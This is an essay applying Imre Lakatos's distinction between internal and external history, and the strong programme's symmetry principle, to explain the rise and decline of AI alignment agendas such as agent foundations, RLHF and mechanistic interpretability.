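# Internal and External Explanations in the History of AI Alignment Research

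## Research programmes and the alignment agendas discussed here

Historians of physics and biology have long argued over whether lines of research grow or die because of their results or their circumstances. The same question now comes up about AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. In little more than a decade, some alignment agendas (sustained lines of research, each with its own assumptions, methods and researchers) have grown from a handful of people to hundreds, while others have moved to the margins. Such changes can be explained by results, such as a proof failing or a training method working, or by circumstances, such as a funder losing interest or a company needing something it can sell.

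Much of the vocabulary for telling internal and external explanations apart comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, who distinguished "internal" from "external" history. He was trying to settle a dispute between two other philosophers of science, Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should drop a theory once such an observation is made. Kuhn replied that scientists do not work this way. They spend long periods inside a shared framework, blame themselves when nature does not fit it, and change frameworks only in rare revolutions. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk summing up his views, Lakatos (1973) held that Popper had the history wrong and that Kuhn had made scientific change look like religious conversion. He argued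 that scientists do keep theories that the facts contradict, and that they are often right to. He wanted a standard that allows for this and can still rank one body of work above another.

### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos appraised research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a few assumptions that its scientists have agreed not to give up. In Newton's programme the hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer has to combine these laws with assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are, how fast they move and how the atmosphere bends their light. Lakatos called these additional assumptions the protective belt.

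The name comes from what happens when a prediction fails. Write H for the hard core, A for the belt, and O for an observation that follows from the two together. If O does not occur, H and A cannot both be true, but logic alone does not settle which is at fault. Scientists in the programme keep H and revise A, a policy that Lakatos called the negative heuristic. Each programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints about how to revise A. If a planet strays from its calculated path, for example, an obvious step for a Newtonian is to look for another body pulling on it.

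Astronomers found Neptune this way. By the 1840s Uranus was visibly off the orbit Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, looked for it on the night he received Le Verrier's letter and found it within one degree of the predicted position. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), a paper that applies Lakatos's standards to a dispute in quantum physics, calls the episode a textbook case of a progressive programme.

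The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two conditions for a research programme to be "progressive". Each new theory in the series must make novel predictions, and some of those predictions must come true. A prediction is novel if neither a rival programme nor common knowledge would have led anyone to expect it, so a dropped stone falling to the ground does not count in favour of Newton's programme. A programme degenerates when its new versions yield no novel predictions, or only false ones, and its defenders turn to accommodating facts that are already known. Lakatos's favourite example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society and explained afterwards why it had come in Russia.

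Proposing an unseen planet had explained the orbit of Uranus, but the same approach failed for Mercury. Mercury's point of closest approach to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen body, a planet or a belt of asteroids inside Mercury's orbit. The supposed planet was named Vulcan, and several observers reported seeing it. Le Verrier adjusted its orbit as the reports came in and predicted when it would cross the face of the Sun. When it did not appear, he adjusted the orbit again. Astronomers were still looking in 1908. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the whole discrepancy without an extra planet. Lakatos nonetheless thought that astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory until then, because one failed fix was not enough reason to abandon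 a programme with a long record of success and no better rival.

Le Verrier's reasoning in 1859 looked no worse than his reasoning in 1846, and only later telescope observations revealed the difference. Lakatos accepted that his methodology therefore does not offer "instant rationality". A young programme may need decades before it predicts anything, and a scientist can honestly stay with a degenerating one and try to turn it round. Verdicts can also change. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme which explains group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating beside its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, researchers discovered the Flynn effect, large gains in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "at least a bit embarrassing" for the method, although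 the method allows for such reversals. A historian who calls a programme "degenerating" is therefore describing its state at a certain date. This does not by itself explain why people left, since by Lakatos's rules they could reasonably have stayed.

### Programmes that make no empirical predictions

Some research does not aim to predict observations. Lakatos had a standard for judging this kind of research too, and it seems to be older than his standard about novel facts. He developed it for philosophy and mathematics in a 1968 paper that criticized the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic, the attempt to measure how strongly evidence supports a theory.

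The standard concerns what happens to the original problem. Researchers trying to solve it find that they must first solve several smaller problems. They solve some of these, and the rest break up into still smaller ones. Because there is always something to publish, the work looks healthy to the people doing it, even though it may be moving away from the question that made it matter. Lakatos wrote that in the extreme case researchers end up solving "no other problems but those which one has oneself created" while pursuing the original one, and he called this a degenerating problem-shift. On this view, moving away from the original problem is not a fault in itself, since a programme has done well if its researchers fail at what they set out to do but solve something more interesting instead.

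This test is harder to apply than the one about planets, because someone has to judge whether the new problem is more or less interesting than the old one, and whether a sub-problem is a necessary step or a detour. The people best placed to judge are usually those working on the problem, and nobody can check their judgment against an observation, as astronomers can with a telescope.

### The three agendas

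Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what a rational agent is. Its founding document, Soares and Fallenstein's technical report *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), compared the state of AI theory to that of chess before computers. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play chess, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the tree of possible moves. It was far too slow to run, but it made clear what a practical program had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for general intelligence. One of their open problems involves an agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The copy is bound to make the same choice as the agent, yet standard causal reasoning treats the copy's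 choice as fixed and recommends betrayal. The problem is to work out what a correct decision theory would recommend, and how it would handle a copy that matches only 98% of the time. The agenda appeared in December 2014 and got the name "agent foundations" in 2016, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It was most prominent in the mid-2010s, and a small group still pursues it.

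Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the first so that its answers score well with the second. The method can be only as good as the raters' judgement. Scalable oversight addresses this limit with methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at an academic alignment centre, lists RLHF and scalable oversight separately, but their histories are connected. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that learning from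 human comparisons could work, and RLHF became a standard step in making chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", a broad category of methods that adjust models based on their outputs, including RLHF. It estimates that 2 to 20 work full-time on weak-to-strong generalization, a form of oversight in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The difference is large enough that it is probably real, but the figures are rough because the reviewers were not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

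Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. Training sets millions or billions of numbers in the network, and nobody can simply read off what they do. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers use sparse coding, which re-describes a network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers hope to catch a model that is planning to deceive even when its answers look harmless. The agenda took shape around 2020 and became one of the field's largest over the next few years. In 2025, Arb Research estimated that sparse coding alone had 50 to 100 full-time researchers and listed its source of funding as "everyone, roughly".

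Each agenda has something like what Lakatos called a hard core. For agent foundations, it might be Soares and Fallenstein's claim that in safety-critical work "certain theoretical insights come first". For iterative alignment, Arb Research listed working assumptions, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Interpretability researchers have to assume that a network's computations break down into parts a person can understand. But these accounts of each hard core are outsiders' reconstructions, and people working within the same agenda often disagree about them.

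The standards of appraisal also fit these agendas unevenly. Agent foundations falls mostly under the standard for non-empirical work. Interpretability researchers can make predictions that may turn out to be wrong, for instance about what a model will do if they suppress one of its features. RLHF is hard to place because it is a technique, which people adopt when it gives them the behaviour they want, whether or not anyone has learned a new fact.

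### The institutions and the forums

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the agent foundations agenda and employed many of the people who worked on it.

Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of work on AI safety. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion to causes including global health, animal rights and AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It also paid for Arb Research's review.

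Three companies build leading AI models and employ alignment researchers. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In 2025 Arb Research found public statements of an alignment agenda from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For OpenAI, it found only one researcher's personal views.

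Much of the argument takes place on three websites. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, the AI Alignment Forum is a more technical site linked to it, and the Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Posts appear without journal review, and critics reply in the comments, often within hours. Some of the field's main documents exist only as posts, so Arb Research reviewed a year of Alignment Forum posts as well as the formal papers. Company researchers, independent researchers and grantmakers all write on these sites, sometimes about one another's work.

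## What Lakatos meant by internal and external history

A historian who says that an agenda declined because of its circumstances and not its results needs a way to tell the two apart. Lakatos proposed one in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970), a paper for that year's meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. The paper also appears, with a later postscript, in his posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978).

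Lakatos started from the claim that "history of science without philosophy of science is blind". Historians cannot record everything, and what they look for depends on what they think good science is. Lakatos called a theory of good science a methodology. He meant a set of rules for judging theories that scientists have already worked out, not the rule book for making discoveries that people had hoped for in the seventeenth century. A historian can apply these rules to actual history, which is the whole record before anyone sorts it, and pick out the steps that were rational by them. The resulting account is a rational reconstruction, and it covers internal history. The rest is external history, which the historian has to explain by psychology, politics, economics or some other empirical study of people.

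### Two meanings of "internal"

Historians already used these words in another sense. Internal history, Lakatos noted, is "usually defined as intellectual history; 'external history' as social history". In that usage, ideas, experiments and dealings among scientists are internal, while the influence of the economy, politics or religion is external. He called his own division "unorthodox" because it depends only on whether a step can be shown to be rational under the methodology. Suppose a physicist prefers a theory because she thinks God must have made the universe simple. Her reason is an idea, so most historians would call it internal, but it is external under a methodology that gives such beliefs no weight. Lakatos also thought that some quarrels over who made a prediction first belong to internal history, even though they are social matters.

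In *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*, Dimitrakos reports Kuhn's objection that this internal history is "far narrower than that of the historian". Dimitrakos agrees but thinks Lakatos had a good reason for the change. The usual division only reflects what each period treated as part of scientific life, while Lakatos's separates explanations that also justify a belief from those that don't. If a chemist thinks that sodium conducts electricity because she believes that all metals do and that sodium is a metal, those beliefs both explain and justify her conclusion. If she thinks so because the thought makes her feel secure, that explanation may be just as true, but it doesn't justify her conclusion.

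Some events count as external under any methodology. Mendelian genetics disappeared from Soviet Russia in the 1950s, and Lakatos wrote that no theory of rationality would ever explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's who came to dominate Soviet biology and persecuted the Mendelians.

Other cases depend on what the scientist was trying to do. Descartes held that a whirling fluid carries the planets around the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this fairly rational as an attempt to explain the planets' motion on Copernican lines. It was much more rational if Descartes also wanted to avoid contradicting the Church, which taught that the Earth does not move. He defined motion as motion relative to the surrounding matter, so in his theory the Earth is at rest in the fluid that carries it. A historian can use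 the same facts to describe the Church either as an outside influence that distorted his physics or as the source of one condition in a problem that he solved well.

Even an internal explanation needs some psychology. In the postscript, Lakatos imagined a historian who has shown that theory T1 was better than theory T2 at a certain date. This does not show that anyone thought so at the time. To conclude that scientists did, the historian must also assume that scientists accept the better theory, other things being equal, and that nothing prevented them from doing so: they had not misread either theory, they had access to the books, and T1 did not conflict with their religion or ideology. Explaining why they chose to work on T1 requires further and stronger psychological assumptions. An explanation that relies on such assumptions still counts as internal because the verdict on the theories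 is one of its premises.

Lakatos called internal history "primary" and external history "only secondary", because nobody can say what needs an external explanation until they know what the internal one leaves unexplained. He and his co-author Elie Zahar applied this to Copernicus, who in 1543 published a system with the Sun at the centre, where Ptolemy had put the Earth. They argued that Copernicus's programme was simply better, and that given a suitable genius the advance could have come at almost any time since antiquity, so "external history in this case is not only secondary; it is nearly redundant." In a footnote, however, they concede that why the revolution came when it did remains a "very important" question, and a purely external one. People who ask about the rise of a research agenda often want to know why it grew at one time and place and not another, and they need external history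 to answer that.

### What each methodology leaves out

Lakatos compared four methodologies, including inductivism. Inductivists hold that science should accept only hard facts and generalizations proved from them. The high points of their internal history are discoveries such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler drew from Tycho Brahe's observations. Inductivism doesn't explain why scientists collected these facts and not others, so the explanation has to come from external history. An inductivist can consistently accept the crude Marxist view that social needs determine which problems scientists choose. Inductivists also have to find psychological causes for the respect that many great scientists had for metaphysics.

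Some of the inductivists' favourite examples do not fit their account. Newton thought he had deduced his law of gravitation from Kepler's results. But Kepler's planets move in ellipses, and under Newton's theory the planets pull on one another, so none moves in an exact ellipse. André-Marie Ampère announced in the title of his book that he had deduced his theory of electromagnetism "unequivocally" from experiment. Lakatos pointed out that Ampère admitted at the end of the book that he had never performed some of the experiments.

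Conventionalists treat a theory as a filing system for facts. Scientists may build the system around any idea, and they make progress when they replace a clumsy system with a simpler one. Conventionalism can count more of the past as rational than inductivism can, because it permits speculation. External history has to explain why scientists tried one system and not another before anyone could compare their merits. The standard example of progress was Copernicus's system, which was supposed to be simpler than Ptolemy's. Lakatos credited Kuhn's study of the original sources with refuting this. Copernicus's system was at least as complex, so if it was rational for astronomers to adopt it, it was for some reason other than simplicity.

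For a falsificationist such as Popper, internal history consists of bold theories and the experiments that refute them. External history includes the sources of those theories, often metaphysics or myth, and the behaviour of scientists who keep working on a refuted theory or who believe that an experiment has proved their theory, though on Popper's view experiments can only refute theories.

In Lakatos's own methodology, internal history is a long rivalry between research programmes. One of his examples began in 1815, when the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as the unit. Many measurements disagreed, including chlorine's, at about 35.5. For a century Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and tried to purify them better. Some chemists gave up, including Jean Stas, who concluded in 1860 that the hypothesis had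 no foundation. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving alike in every chemical reaction. The measured weight of pure chlorine is therefore an average, and Prout had been roughly right about the individual atoms.

Lakatos held that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate the programme. Setbacks led many chemists to leave it for other programmes that offered "cheaper successes" at the time. He remarked that nobody can fully understand the history of science without "mob-psychology". His methodology so leaves quite a lot to external history, including how fast programmes develop and why scientists have mistaken beliefs about what they are doing.

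The table shows how five episodes change sides when a historian gives up falsificationism for Lakatos's methodology.

| Episode | For a falsificationist | For Lakatos |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists keep Newton's theory although Mercury's orbit contradicts it | External: they ignore a refutation | Internal: they defend a promising programme |
| A metaphysical idea guides a line of research | External: it prompts theories from outside science | Internal: it can be the programme's hard core |
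| Max Planck dislikes his own radiation formula of 1900 | External: a mood | Internal: he rightly sees that it is a patch |
| Astronomers dispute who first predicted the phases of Venus | External: vanity | Internal: the answer affects which programme is ahead |
| Scientists drop a theory after one contrary experiment, with no better theory available | Internal: they respect a refutation | External: they give up too soon |

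The phases of Venus matter to Lakatos because the followers of Copernicus had predicted them, while the followers of Tycho Brahe, who kept the Earth at the centre, could only fit them into their theory afterwards. By contrast, he left to sociologists the dispute over whether Le Verrier or the English astronomer John Couch Adams discovered Neptune. Both men were Newtonians, so the discovery strengthened the same programme whoever made it.

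The line between internal and external history depends on the historian's standard of rationality, so the statement that researchers left a field "for external reasons" is incomplete until the historian says by which standard they had no good reason to leave.

### The 56 years of Mercury's anomaly

Lakatos returned most often to the case of Mercury's orbit, an anomaly that Newtonians tolerated for 56 years before Einstein explained it. Popper had challenged psychoanalysts to say in advance which observations would make them give up psychoanalysis, and he took their silence as a sign of intellectual dishonesty. Lakatos put the same question to an imaginary Newtonian and thought that the Newtonian would have no answer either. By Popper's rule, some of the best physicists in Europe behaved irrationally for two generations, and a falsificationist historian has to look for the cause outside science,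 perhaps in deference to Newton or in the conservatism of senior professors.

On Lakatos's view, there is no such cause to look for, because the physicists were right to keep a successful programme that had no better rival. Lakatos also considered a milder version of Popper's rule, in which a failed prediction counts against the whole system of theories and assumptions, so scientists may save their central theory by changing a minor assumption. Under this version, Le Verrier's search for an unseen planet would be acceptable, but the many physicists who shelved the problem would still be wrong to do so.

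The episode also shows that the line between internal and external history can move within one methodology. Lakatos at first counted only previously unknown facts as novel. By that definition, Einstein earned no special credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, and anyone impressed by the explanation was giving it too much weight. Zahar proposed, and Lakatos accepted, that a fact is novel if it played no part in the design of the theory that explains it. Mercury's orbit had played no part in Einstein's original design, so explaining it now counted as "dramatic" support for his theory, and it was rational to be impressed.

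### How to choose between methodologies

If each methodology sorts the past differently, a historian needs a reason to prefer one of them. Lakatos first tried rejecting any methodology that clashes with what leading scientists regard as good science, a test modelled on Popper's rule for theories. Falsificationism fails this test because scientists admired Newton's theory despite its anomalies. But every methodology fails it, including Lakatos's own, since "no set of human judgments is completely rational". As an example against his own methodology, he cited an experiment that contradicted the parity principle in physics, which says roughly that nature does not distinguish left from right. The experiment had an immediate effect, although by his rules no single experiment should be able to defeat a theory.

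He therefore replaced the pass-or-fail test with a comparison. The better methodology accounts for more of actual history as rational, and it leads historians to facts they would not otherwise have looked for. For example, Lakatos predicted that where a falsificationist sees one decisive experiment, historians would find a long contest that began before the experiment and ended after it. In *Beyond footnotes*, a partial defence of Lakatos's views on history, Schindler (2024) calls the core of this idea the "maximization of rational facts", meaning that the methodology that accounts for more historical facts as rational is preferable.

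Lakatos therefore warned that an "impressive" or "sweeping" external explanation is "usually the hallmark of a weak methodological substructure". He had in mind sociologists who accept, perhaps without noticing, that a certain experiment refuted a theory, and who then explain the theory's remaining supporters as an establishment defending its power. If it was still reasonable to support the theory, the sociologists have explained an irrationality that did not exist. The warning gives a historian reason to check whether a better account of the arguments would remove the puzzle. Since Lakatos wrote only "usually", it does not show that a particular external explanation is false.

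Lakatos also did not want to explain everything internally. He imagined all astronomers suddenly converting to astrology while their own research programmes were doing well. He would have regarded this as a "horrifying problem" that called for an external explanation, and he complained that a follower of Kuhn would see only another scientific revolution. He assumed that good and bad changes of mind need different kinds of explanation. Sociologists who accept the symmetry principle deny this, because the principle requires the same kinds of cause to explain both.

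The test's obvious weakness is that historical facts are not equally important. Schindler concedes that historians would have to weight them and might disagree about the weights. One methodology might account for one important group of facts and its rival for another, with little overlap, and then the larger total would not show which methodology was better. It is also unclear what counts as one fact. Newtonians' patience with Mercury could count as a single fact or as thousands of separate decisions over 56 years. Schindler answers that nobody should expect a mechanical procedure for settling philosophical disputes. That is fair, but it limits the test to supporting a judgment rather than providing a measurement.

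A simple count would also favour a methodology so lenient that it ruled out almost nothing, and critics thought Lakatos's was nearly that lenient. He allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme with no time limit, which led the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to call his standards "verbal ornaments". Alan Musgrave, also a philosopher, asked when a historian should stop explaining such loyalty internally. Lakatos answered that scientists could rationally take the risk of staying with such a programme as long as they did not deny the risk: "What one must not do is to deny its poor public record." He added that journal editors should generally refuse to publish these scientists' papers and that research foundations should generally refuse to fund them.

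This answer gives the historian a reason to look at how candid scientists were about their prospects, although that is often harder to find out than what they worked on. It also means that a funder's decision to withdraw is not external merely because it concerns money, since a funder who withdraws from a degenerating programme is doing what the methodology recommends.

Schindler also questions whether Lakatos wins by his own test. Kuhn, too, gave reasons why scientists should put up with anomalies. They would get little work done if they stopped for each one, and because every theory conflicts with some data, they would have no theory at all if they tolerated no anomalies. Schindler finds no historical facts that Lakatos could explain as rational and Kuhn could not.

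### The quarrel over the footnotes

Much of the paper's bad reputation comes from Lakatos's suggestion that a historian could tell the internal history in the main text and "indicate in the footnotes how actual history 'misbehaved'".

Lakatos had already done this in an earlier essay. In the main text, he wrote that Prout "knew very well that anomalies abounded" and put them down to impure samples. The footnote begins, "Alas, all this is rational reconstruction rather than actual history." Prout had denied that there were any anomalies, and he believed that the atomic weight of chlorine was exactly 36. In the same essay, Lakatos described the research programme that Niels Bohr began in 1913 with his model of the atom. He wrote in the main text that Bohr planned from the start to take the spin of the electron into account, but according to the footnote, Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926.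 Lakatos did warn readers to take some of his statements about Bohr "not with a grain, but with tons, of salt".

Lakatos wrote this way because he understood internal history to be about programmes, not about what went on in anybody's head. Electron spin fitted naturally into the plan of Bohr's programme, so a history of the programme should include it, even if Bohr did not think of it in 1913. Lakatos likewise wrote that "the Proutian programme is not Prout's programme".

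Historians and philosophers were appalled. The historian of physics Gerald Holton called the treatment of Bohr an "ahistorical parody that makes one's hair stand on end" (quoted by Schindler). Kuhn commented on the paper at the 1970 meeting. In his reply, *Notes on Lakatos* (1970), he said that he had long admired Lakatos's work, but that what Lakatos conceived as history was "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples". The published proceedings accidentally moved Lakatos's own notes to the end of his paper. The editor expressed regret because, according to the paper's first page, the notes "form an integral part" of it.

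In the postscript, Lakatos called the suggestion a "rather unsuccessful joke". He protested that he had never said people ought to write history this way, and that he had done so only once, in his early work on mathematics. The second claim is wrong. Schindler points to the footnote about chlorine, and Lakatos himself mentions in his 1970 paper that he had used the device for both Prout and Bohr. His reply to Kuhn's charge itself was more persuasive. He argued that all histories of science are philosophies fabricating examples, since every historian selects and interprets, and that some fabrications are better than others.

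Schindler objects to distorting the facts but thinks that these two distortions were minor, and that a historian can reconstruct the reasoning behind a scientific change without misreporting anything. The distortion does seem minor in Bohr's case, provided that nobody takes "Bohr's programme" to mean Bohr's opinions. The case of Prout is a little more serious. Lakatos wanted to show that scientists can rationally hold on to a theory against evidence they know about, but Prout thought that the evidence agreed with him. Some later chemists did hold on to the theory in this way. In 1860, for example, Jean Charles Marignac accepted that Stas's experiments were exact but still argued that imperfect methods might explain the results. Lakatos could have used Marignac to make his point without distorting the facts.

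Kuhn also accused Lakatos of circularity. In a passage that Dimitrakos quotes, he argued that if a methodology supplies all the criteria by which the historian selects and interprets the facts, the facts cannot "react back" on the methodology and change it. Supporters of a rival methodology also have no reason to be impressed when Lakatos presents an episode as rational, since they can reply that it was irrational and belongs to external history.

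Schindler answers that each methodology should be tested by how much it can account for of actual history, the record before anyone sorts it. This works only if the two sides can agree on what happened before they argue about whether it was rational. Kuhn doubted that they could, since the facts in a historical narrative exist only after a good deal of interpretation. Schindler takes this to be the most serious difficulty for any such project. In a 1980 review that Dimitrakos also quotes, Kuhn advised writing the narrative first and, as far as possible, putting off the question of rationality until it is finished. Lakatos thought this order was impossible, because a historian with no view of what good science is would not know what to include.

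## Whether success and failure need different kinds of explanation

Historians who agree about which decisions in a science were rational can still disagree about how to explain them. Lakatos used social causes mainly to explain irrational decisions, but a group of sociologists replied that every belief has social causes, including beliefs that turn out to be right.

### The asymmetric view

Lakatos's side of this dispute rests on four premises.

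1. A historian can work out whether it was rational for someone to hold a belief, given the evidence available at the time.
2. If it was rational, the reasons for the belief are enough to explain why the person held it.
3. If it was not rational, those reasons cannot explain it, so something else must.
4. That something else is a psychological or social cause.

On the asymmetric view, then, historians need social causes only where evidence and reasoning don't explain a scientist's conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* calls this an "inertial principle". In Newton's physics, a body moving steadily in a straight line needs no force to keep it going, so only a change in its motion needs explaining. The asymmetric view treats a scientist who follows the evidence like that body.

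The American philosopher Larry Laudan stated the view in its strictest form in 1977. *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* (Freedman, 2005) quotes his "arationality assumption", which says that the sociology of knowledge "may step in to explain beliefs if and only if" their rational merits cannot explain them.

Laudan's rule separates two academic disciplines and excludes sociologists from explaining rational beliefs. Lakatos was less strict. He thought the Copernican revolution was rational but left its timing to external history.

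Lakatos and Laudan also measured rationality differently. Lakatos looked for novel predictions, while Laudan counted the problems a line of research had solved, weighted by their importance. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory with the best overall record but work on whatever is currently solving problems fastest. On his view, it can be rational to join a young line of research that has achieved little so far, but staying with a slow one is harder to defend. Lakatos set no time limit on staying, so a follower of Laudan would probably turn to sociological explanations sooner.

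Laudan measured past progress by present standards, regardless of what scientists at the time were trying to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how such a judgment could explain what those scientists did. If nobody at the time held these standards, it is hard to see how meeting them could have led anyone to a belief.

### The strong programme

The main opposition came from the University of Edinburgh, where David Bloor, Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin taught in the Science Studies Unit. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor set out what he called the strong programme in the sociology of knowledge. It makes four requirements of a sociological explanation:

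- It should be causal, meaning that it identifies the conditions that bring a belief about. Bloor expected other causes to work alongside the social ones.
- It should be impartial. True and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones.
- It should be symmetrical, using the same types of cause for the beliefs on both sides.
- It should be reflexive, so that it applies to sociology too.

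Impartiality alone contradicts Laudan, because it requires a causal explanation of rational beliefs. Bloor's symmetry principle adds that the same types of cause must explain rational and irrational beliefs, though the causes need not be identical. For example, if one physicist accepted a theory because of her training and another rejected it because of his, the explanations would still be symmetrical.

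*A Tension in the Strong Program* (Shahryari, 2021) reports one of Bloor's arguments for explaining success and failure by the same kinds of causes. If historians first decide who was right and then choose the kind of cause to match, the causes they find will reflect their own verdicts. Those verdicts are a poor guide to causes, since scientists may yet overturn today's theories.

In a chapter of Hronszky, Feher and Dajka's *Scientific Knowledge Socialized* (1988), Bloor also compared Laudan's position to a theological one. In the nineteenth century, Ferdinand Christian Baur and other Tübingen theologians explained New Testament doctrines by the competing interests of parties in the early Church. Their opponents, whom Baur called supernaturalists, explained correct doctrine by divine inspiration and heresy by ambition, ignorance or sin. Laudan had written that when a thinker does what is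 rational, "we need enquire no further into the causes of his action". Bloor replaced the rational thinker in this statement with an orthodox Christian and got a fair statement of supernaturalism. The parody shows how an asymmetric rule can shield a favoured doctrine from inquiry, but it does not show that the rule is wrong about science. A rationalist can reply that people can check the evidence for a theory but not a claim to inspiration.

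In the same chapter, Bloor pointed out that if both sides in a dispute were rational, their rationality cannot explain why they disagreed. This is a serious problem for Lakatos, whose rules often allow a scientist either to stay with a programme or to leave it. In those cases, something other than rationality must explain why some stay and others leave.

In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor said that the symmetry principle requires "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. He rejected the view, often held by critics, that it makes all beliefs equally valid, and said that the strong programme had never denied the influence of evidence or the material world. The philosopher Mary Hesse, writing in Hronszky and colleagues' collection, imagined an anthropologist living among the physicists of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. The anthropologist would need to learn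 the physicists' own rules for testing and arguing, and would then ask how they came to hold them. On this reading, a symmetrical history can report scientists' reasons in full.

Hesse's example of a social explanation of a successful theory was Paul Forman's study of German physicists after the First World War. They gave up strict causality in quantum physics, and Forman traced this to a hostility to mechanistic science in the intellectual world around them. John Hendry replied that the physicists were more isolated from that world than Forman allowed. Even if Forman was right, the case does not decide between Bloor and Laudan. Forman argued that developments within physics were not enough to explain the change, and Laudan's rule allows social explanations in exactly such cases.

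### Two teams that were both right

An invented case shows the difference between the two views more clearly. Suppose two teams take up the same alignment agenda in the same year. One, the evidence team, has compared the published experiments and concluded that the agenda is doing better than its rivals. The other, the grant team, has not looked at the experiments, but a foundation has offered it three years of salaries to work on the agenda. Ten years later, the agenda's central claim turns out to be true.

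The proof came ten years after the choice, so a historian cannot say that either team chose the agenda because it was right. This does not affect the four premises, which concern rationality and not truth. But they give a clear answer only if "rational" describes how a team reached its decision. Under the arationality assumption, the agenda's merits explain the evidence team's choice, and a sociologist has to explain the grant team's. Laudan's other sentence, the one that Bloor parodied, leads to a different answer. The grant team joined the better agenda, which was the rational thing to do, so a historian who followed that sentence would enquire no further and never find out about the grant.

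Lakatos's version has a similar gap. He writes internal history as a history of programmes, so he could describe both teams as joining a progressive one. He assumes that scientists normally choose the better programme, which would explain why the evidence team joined but not why the grant team did, since it did not choose that way.

The grant team may not have been irrational either, since it needed money and this was a way to get it. The grant explains what the team worked on but doesn't settle what it believed. Historians of a research field often want to explain what people worked on, and money can be a good explanation of that.

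A symmetrical historian asks the same things about both teams. This means asking who trained the evidence team to trust experiments of this kind and who paid its members while they read. It also means asking whether the grant team found the arguments plausible and why the foundation picked this agenda. The foundation's staff may have read the same experiments. If so, the evidence influenced both teams, but it influenced the grant team through the foundation's funding, which a historian would miss by citing only the grant.

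Historians who use the same kinds of explanation for success and failure must still be able to describe a difference between the teams. If the experiments had failed to replicate, the evidence team would have left, while the grant team would have stayed until the money ran out.

### Reasons as causes

Freedman argues that the words "same type" prevent Bloor from stating differences like this one. Freedman accepts that every belief has causes and that communities make their own standards of rationality. But once people hold a standard, it affects what they believe. Suppose someone glances out of the window and believes there is a bird on the sill. The next day she asks whether that belief was reliable. She remembers that she was wide awake, the sun was out and she heard the bird chirp, and she concludes that there was a bird. Her eyesight explains the belief she formed at the window. To explain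 why she still holds it after thinking it over, a historian also has to mention her standards for a reliable belief.

Freedman then asks whether a commitment to such standards is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. If it is, on the grounds that all causes of belief are ultimately social, the symmetry principle rules nothing out. If it isn't, historians will sometimes need different types of cause for different beliefs. Freedman's position still differs from Laudan's, because the merits of a belief do not explain it by themselves. The historian has to show that the evidence team held certain standards and applied them. Freedman calls for a classification of causes but does not supply one, so it remains unclear how different two causes must be to count as different types.

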